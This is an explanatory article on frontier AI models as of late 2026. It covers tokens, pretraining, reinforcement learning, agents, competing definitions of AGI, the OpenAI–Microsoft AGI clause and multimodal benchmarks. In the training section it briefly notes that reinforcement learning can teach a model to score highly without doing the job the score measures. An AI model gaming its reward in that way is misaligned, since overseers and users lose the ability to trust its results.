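# Frontier AI, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and why policy struggles to keep pace

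## Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, which run behind ChatGPT. People use them to write software, to search and summarise documents, and increasingly to carry out long jobs with little supervision. Most of the companies that build them also say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) on the technology blog TecAdmin. Governments have found it hard to write rules for a product that changes this quickly.

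### Models and tokens

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. Text goes in as a list of numbers, the function combines them with billions of stored values, called parameters or weights, and software turns the resulting numbers back into text. A training process sets the weights. Nobody can yet tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so developers have to test each new model to find out. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them to process any one piece of text, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

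Those pieces of text are tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a long one or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. A multimodal model handles other data in much the same way. It cuts images into small patches and recordings into short slices, then turns each piece into numbers that the same network can process. According to TecAdmin, the Gemini 4 models take text, images, audio, video and PDF files, while Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, takes text and images and returns only text.

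Tokens also measure a model's context window, which is the amount of material it can work with at once. For most of the current models, the window is about a million tokens, or some 750,000 English words. Developers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). At those rates, sending in a 100,000-token report and getting back 5,000 tokens of analysis costs one dollar. The same request to Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, costs a little over one cent at the prices in Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

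### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute

Training begins with pretraining, for which the developer assembles trillions of tokens of text, code and other data. At each position in the data, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. After each batch, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error. Although nobody labels or explains the data, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming skill because all of them help to predict text.

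Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers then train the model further, test it and adjust its behaviour, as Fraza explained in *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). This Ukrainian report covers Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. A company can postpone a pretraining run because it is a large project with a start date.

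Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a program that tests the model's code or checks a mathematical answer. For conversation, it is often a second model trained on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Pretraining can only draw on what people have already written or recorded, but reinforcement learning lets a model find methods that no example in the data demonstrated, provided that a grader can score the results. It works best where scoring is easy and reliable, which is one reason progress in code and mathematics has been so fast. A well-known weakness is that training rewards the score, so a model may learn to score highly without doing the job that the score was supposed to measure.

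Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Customers can usually choose how much reasoning a model does. GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest generation, has five settings, from "low" to "max", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) charts performance against the effort setting instead of giving a single number. One model can therefore have several scores on the same test, which complicates comparisons between companies' products.

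Training compute measures how much calculation went into all this. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and four more to work out the adjustment. Take a model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, and suppose purely for illustration that its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning comes on top, because the model has to generate all those attempts.

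Training compute is a measure of input. It leaves out data quality, improvements in method, and the computation a model does after release when it works at length on a hard question, so two models with equal training compute can differ widely in ability. Some laws use training compute as a threshold because a company can estimate it before the model exists.

### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces output, but it becomes an agent when software around it, often called a harness, gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for typing commands to a computer. The model writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next step. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the harness stops it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude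 Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model that can make plans, use browsers and terminals, and run autonomously. The company says that for many developers the agent era began with its Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

Long tasks are hard for AI agents because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never fixes a mistake, will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their errors, so they can do considerably better. Even so, making each step slightly more reliable lets an agent finish much longer tasks.

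Developers now also run many agents together. In an experiment that Mediasat described, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage and a windowed interface. This single demonstration, by an employee of the company that sells the model, gives little idea of how often such projects succeed. When Google opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model to customers, it also previewed a feature that divides one instruction among several agents for design, coding and checking, as Mynavi News reported in *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026).

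### AGI, narrow AI and superintelligence

A working definition of AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of task. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, far outperforms people at this task but cannot do unrelated ones, such as writing a letter. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field.

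The definition of AGI is disputed, and the working definition doesn't specify which tasks count, how many make "most", or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. OpenAI's research site describes AGI even more loosely, as "a system that can solve human-level problems". When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

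### The developers and their current models

Each large developer sells a family of models at different prices. Anthropic's range rises from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, with prices from $0.10 per million input tokens to $40 per million output tokens (Journal du Net, *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* keeps Astra as the top model and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, and Carbon is the strongest. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon, which offers complex coding and analysis at a lower price.

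The table gives the latest releases of five developers at the start of December 2026.

| Developer | Newest models | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Gemini 4 Neon; Gemini 4 Carbon is the most capable | Neon 18 November 2026; Carbon 10 November 2026 |
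| Meta (US) | Muse Ember, a small model that works alongside the larger Muse Wonder | 9 November 2026 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 |

Other leading developers include xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which builds the Grok models, and Mistral AI in Paris, the best-known European developer. Those in China include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM).

The size of the gap between leading AI developers is partly a matter of opinion. Fraza reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap between the leading American companies at only a few months and the American lead over Chinese models at usually no more than six to twelve months. Amodei was explaining how a six-week delay would hurt his company, so he had some reason to stress how small these gaps are.

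Competition is also visible in prices. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI released the two models eleven weeks apart.

Developers also differ in how they release their models. Most sell access over the internet and keep the weights private. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them or enforce limits on their use. Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model that Meta says runs on a high-end desktop computer. Chinese companies have led in open-weight models, and gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) places Meta's model roughly level with theirs. One of them, Alibaba,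 has nevertheless kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

Two paying customers may not get the same capabilities from the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older Opus model answers instead. A test of Fable can therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

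### Releases since ChatGPT

Almost 29 months passed between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 75 days between those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Version numbers are a marketing choice, so the two intervals do not cover equal amounts of progress, but the shorter cycle affects research. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. A careful study of how people work with a model can easily take longer than that to design, run and publish.

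- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI released the full version of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI released GPT-5.
- **24 November 2025:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with claims of the best results on tests of real-world software engineering in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).
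- **8 April 2026:** Meta started its Muse family with Muse Spark, a multimodal model that can use tools and direct other agents, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*.
- **9 July 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6.
- **24 July 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which by its account came close to Claude Fable 5 at half the price.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.
- **22 September 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after tests by outside evaluators, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).
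- **13 October 2026:** Google released Gemini 4 Argon.
- **15 October 2026:** Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open.
- **28 October 2026:** Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) and gave security researchers early access, thirteen days before the general release.
- **9 to 18 November 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI released the models in the table above.

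## What the laboratories say they aim to build

The companies that say they are working towards AGI disagree on what it would be, and one company can use several definitions at once.

### OpenAI's mission and its definitions

OpenAI defined AGI in its April 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this definition regardless of how it does the work. OpenAI did not say whether "most" should be measured by jobs, tasks or wages, or whether manual work is included.

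OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording than the company's Charter, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of autonomy or economic value. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this meant, at what tasks and with what tools, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She also objected to the Charter's wording, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

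In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define AGI or repeat this promise. He wrote instead that the company expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commitment is weaker because it has no trigger and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

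### The other developers' goals

Google DeepMind has treated the definition of AGI as a research problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by its researchers, proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match. It argues that existing tests cover too few of these abilities and rarely make a sound comparison with people.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, and it completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human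 speed, alone or together. This definition is much more demanding than the Charter's, and it depends on hardware as well as ability, because a single slow copy of the model would not qualify.

Meta and xAI have described their goals in vaguer terms. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own aims. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, a goal that is hard to test a model against. Chinese developers use the same terms as American ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

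These companies also spend money on their stated missions. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Altman acknowledged in his principles that buying so much computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explained it by his belief in where AI is going. Spending of this size is good evidence that the managers mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since investors and managers have often put large sums into technologies that disappointed them.

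### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had contracts that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the company's technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft would benefit if the declaration came late or never. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too loose to settle a dispute over whether it had been achieved.

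In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI financially. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but this test has little to do with intelligence. A very profitable system for placing advertisements could pass, while a model that did brilliant scientific work would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

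Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to Microsoft (2025). A declaration would also have fewer consequences than before, because Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with it would still last only until AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

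In April 2026, seven years into their partnership, the two companies agreed on terms that depend on dates and payments rather than on a definition of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

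### Scholarly definitions

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, or the range of tasks it can do at that standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects competing definitions, compares the approach to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

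Above the lowest level of general AI, "Emerging", the performance levels are:

- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert:** at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Virtuoso:** at the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

A general system has to reach the standard across most tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is therefore a Virtuoso but narrow system, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel noted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The models of around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues wanted to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, and did not require them to have a body. They also wanted the tasks to have economic, social or artistic value outside the test.

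One weakness is that the grid has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A finer scale is useful for describing current models, which are far broader than AlphaGo but still fail at many things that people do easily.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental work as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they chose ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of ability tests. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and made each ability worth up to 10 percentage points, so a total of 100% would mean AGI.

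| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

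The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model could reach 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned from one day to the next, so a score of 90% would not mean that a model was 90% as useful as a human colleague. The method also needs people to run and judge many separate tests. As of August 2026, the project's website gave no score for any model newer than GPT-5.

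### Breadth, autonomy, learning and economic value

Each definition emphasizes a different property. A chatbot that answers questions on every school subject is broad, but it may have almost no autonomy if a person has to direct each step. The agents described earlier that built an operating system over eight days worked with great autonomy on one kind of job. Neither example shows that a model can learn a new skill and keep it.

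Some researchers judge AGI mainly by the ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, doing a task well is weak evidence of AGI if the model has already seen millions of examples of it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus similarly argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

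Economic value is another separate measure, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out because they wanted to measure the abilities of one educated person, not the specialised know-how of a whole economy. A system could pass all their tests and still be a poor tax lawyer, and software with one narrow skill can earn billions. Breadth alone does not transform an economy either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel pointed out that a general-purpose technology also has to improve over time, spread to most industries and lead to further inventions.

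### The "AGI era" dispute

The question became public news with GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Five months earlier, a declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the expert panel, with money at stake.

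Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote without qualification on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. The article also noted that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

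Huang gave no definition. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep that value, according to Fortune (2026). Few AI researchers accept building such a company as a definition of AGI.

Marcus called Huang's post "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Business Today reported, and judged that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition. The definition, which Marcus drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, includes mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Very few well-educated adults could write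 such a screenplay, so a model that fails this item might still match most people.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, took the opposite approach. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but such failures would rule out AGI only if AGI must match people at everything. If it must match them only at most tasks, a model could fail at many easy ones and still qualify. Much of the disagreement between Brockman and his critics is about which definition to use.

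Both companies gain if customers and investors believe that AGI has arrived, which is a good reason to seek outside evidence. Financial markets offer one indirect check. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look at inflation-adjusted interest rates, because investors who expected very fast growth would push them up by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Those rates have risen since 2021, but he saw little further effect from Astra. This check shows only what investors expect, and they could be wrong too.

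### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy; better than people at most economically valuable work | No, on present evidence |
| OpenAI's looser wording | "Generally smarter than humans" | Too vague to test |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Better than the best people in most fields; works alone for weeks; millions of fast copies | No |
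| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | As good as the median skilled adult at most tasks | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Not shown, and unlikely |
| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Builds a company worth $1 billion | No known example |

The best evidence on whether AI meets the Charter's standard comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The index gives the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In July 2026 the best agent scored 16%, as The Decoder reported, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Astra came out later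 and may do better, but the Charter requires AI to outperform people at most work, and matching them on a sixth of these projects falls far short of that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multistep office work across several applications. Astra still failed most of the tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, completed only 18.1%, so a later model could soon complete most of them. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol on workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

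These results also show that Astra is not "powerful AI", which must use a computer better than the most capable people do. Astra may already exceed most experts in parts of mathematics, but Amodei's definition requires this across most fields, and the ability to work alone for weeks.

*Levels of AGI* is harder to apply because it has no fixed list of tasks. Astra would rate higher on a list full of mathematics, coding and reading than on one with more practical office work, so two careful people could reach different answers from the same test results.

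Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, memory is the most likely obstacle. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long coding projects and to search its earlier work. This helps with long projects, but a person who could not form new memories would still fail a psychologist's memory test, even if they kept a good diary. Whether such notes should count as learning is disputed, and the question will matter more as the notes improve.

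ARC Prize came closest to testing its own definition of AGI. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles under standard conditions and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the puzzles, unlike much of real life, have fixed rules and clear goals.

Another test, from the writer Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, is whether an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Writing earlier in 2026, Todd answered that this was clearly not so. He thought that some of the gaps were in the models' basic skills, though some people reply that only the surrounding software is missing. Even if those people were right, he argued, a system that nobody has built yet would not count as AGI.

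### OpenAI's targets for automated research

Altman now calls AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. OpenAI has more specific goals. It aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are central to its plans because it expects AI systems that do AI research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years.

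On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an "intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This claim is easier to check than a claim about AGI because it specifies a kind of work and a length of time. But OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements itself, so an outside group would need to repeat the tests before anyone could treat the claim as established.

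## Tests of images, audio and video

In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 did much worse at seeing and hearing than at mathematics. Developers have since released models that hold spoken conversations, translate speech in real time and generate short films with sound. Tests of these abilities are more uneven than tests of text, and many of the newest results come from the companies that sell the models.

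### How one model handles text, pictures and sound

Inside a multimodal model, every token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model handles an image in four steps:

1. Software cuts the image into square patches. The Vision Transformer, a 2020 design from Google that many later models follow, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Each patch contains 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies these numbers by a table of learned weights to produce one vector per patch.
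3. The model adds information about where in the image the patch came from.
4. The image vectors join the text vectors in one sequence. For each token, the network calculates how much to draw on every other token, a process called attention. A question about the colour of a car can then draw on the patches that show the car.

A sound recording is a stream of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 per second. Software cuts it into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch, and a network turns these measurements into audio tokens. Gemini has used 32 tokens per second of audio, according to Google's developer documentation, so an hour of speech takes about 115,000 tokens. Video takes more tokens because every frame is an image. By default, Gemini has sampled one frame per second, which is enough to follow a lecture but can miss a foul in a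 football match.

There are two main ways to generate a picture. In the first, called diffusion, developers train a network to remove noise. They take a real image x₀, mix in random noise ε, and give the network the result:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and a caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real noise. To make a new picture, software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this, often several dozen times. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a latent diffusion model, which runs this process on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end. In Stable Diffusion, a well-known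 open model of this type, compression reduces the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image to 16,384 numbers.

The second way is to predict tokens, much as a language model does. A separate network first learns a codebook, a fixed set of several thousand visual fragments, and the main model predicts which fragment comes next until the picture is complete. The same method works for speech, with a codebook of short sounds. Diffusion can correct the whole picture at each step, whereas a token predictor normally can't go back to fix an early mistake. But token prediction lets a single network generate text, speech and images. Developers also combine the two methods.

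A chain of separate models can be used instead of a single multimodal one. In a chained voice assistant, one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it out. The company gets a written record at each stage and can replace any of the models. However, the delays add up, and the transcript loses tone of voice, hesitation and background sounds. The language model receives the same text whether a caller says "fine" happily or through gritted teeth. A single multimodal model can use all of these cues, but its mistakes are harder to trace.

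### Questions about images, charts and video

Leading models had reached the human range on the best-known visual question-answering tests by the end of 2025. Google published these scores for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the human figures come from the tests' creators.

| Test | Material | People | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions with diagrams, photographs and charts | 73–85% (estimate) | 81.0% |
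| CharXiv, reasoning questions | Charts from scientific papers | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Video-MMMU | Educational videos | 74.4% | 87.6% |

Some of these questions test knowledge as much as sight. Language models could answer many questions in an earlier version of MMMU-Pro without the picture. MMMU-Pro removed those questions and added more answer options, and the models tested scored between 17 and 27 percentage points lower than on the earlier version. A high score on Video-MMMU may also partly reflect what the model already knew about the lecture's subject.

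The word "multimodal" on a results table can also mislead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, from May 2026, lists the model's score as 40.2% on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Only about one in seven of those questions includes an image, so a model could improve its score considerably without getting better at interpreting images.

Models do much worse on some tasks that people find easy. ClockBench, which the researcher Alek Safar published in September 2025, tests the ability to read the time on 180 analogue clocks of varied design. People got 89.1% right and the best of 11 models got 13.3%. By the spring of 2026 the best model had reached 50.1%, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which is rapid progress but still far below the human score.

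An Vo and colleagues identified one cause of such failures in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a stripe to an Adidas-like logo or a leg to an animal, and asked models to count. Accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of picture. The models usually gave the usual number for the unaltered thing, such as three stripes for the logo. This matters for uses such as inspection and medical imaging, where the purpose is to find abnormalities.

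A model watching live video must also decide when to speak. Gemini 4 Live, Google's newest voice model, can watch a camera or screen and comment when something changes. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* claims the best reported scores among comparable systems on two public tests of this skill. Aira, a service that connects blind people with human interpreters over video, is testing a prototype with selected testers alongside its human staff. Keeping the interpreters is sensible because a blind user cannot easily tell when the model has misdescribed a scene.

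### Live conversation and translation

By Google's measurement, Gemini 4 Live starts to speak 0.39 seconds after a request. Its predecessor took 1.44 seconds, according to Business Today's *Google announces Gemini 4 Live*. People in conversation typically leave a gap of about 0.2 seconds, so the new delay is close to natural, while the old one was long enough to be awkward. The 0.39 seconds is the time to the first sound, which may not be the answer. Google says that when a request needs several steps, the model acknowledges the caller at once and does the work while the conversation continues.

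Google reports that scores on Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents on complex tasks, rose from 65.1% to 79.6%. The model achieved the higher score on its high thinking setting. Google does not give the setting for the 0.39-second figure, and more thinking generally takes more time, so the two numbers may not apply to the same call. ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Live* noted that all these improvements came from Google's internal tests, and that products built by other companies would be the real measure.

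The best outside comparison involves older systems. In *τ-Voice* (2026), researchers at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and created the Tau tests, gave voice models 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice models completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% when the callers had varied accents and background noise. The test has since changed, so these percentages can't be compared directly with Google's, but they show how much performance can fall when models work in speech instead of text, and that noise lowers it further.

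Google tested translation automatically on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs. The wait before the translation starts fell from 3.2 to 1.83 seconds, and the quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to UA.News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Live with 0.39-second latency*. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 scored slightly higher on quality, at 0.66, but its delay was nearly twice as long, according to 24 Канал's *Пауза исчезает*. Since Google published a result in which a competitor beat it, the test was probably not designed only to flatter its own model. Still, Google's product covers more than 70 languages, which makes over 2,400 possible pairs, and good results in 12 of them are weak evidence of how well it translates between two rarely translated languages. An automatic score also doesn't fully reflect how much harm an error can do, such as the difference between a wrong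 dose in a clinic and a clumsy phrase at a market stall.

### Generated video

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Google released to businesses and developers on 5 November 2026, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds with sound. The previous version, from late August, could make clips of up to 10 seconds. Video costs $0.07 a second at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. Users can supply pictures of a person or product for the model to follow, then change the lighting, background or an object by describing the change. Google says 15 seconds is enough for a whole social media advertisement, according to Infobae's *Qué ofrece Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash para la creación de clips* (2026).

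Much of the practical gain is in editing. The technology often needs several attempts, so it helps that a user can make a cheap draft at low resolution, correct one detail without regenerating everything, and raise the quality of only the takes worth keeping.

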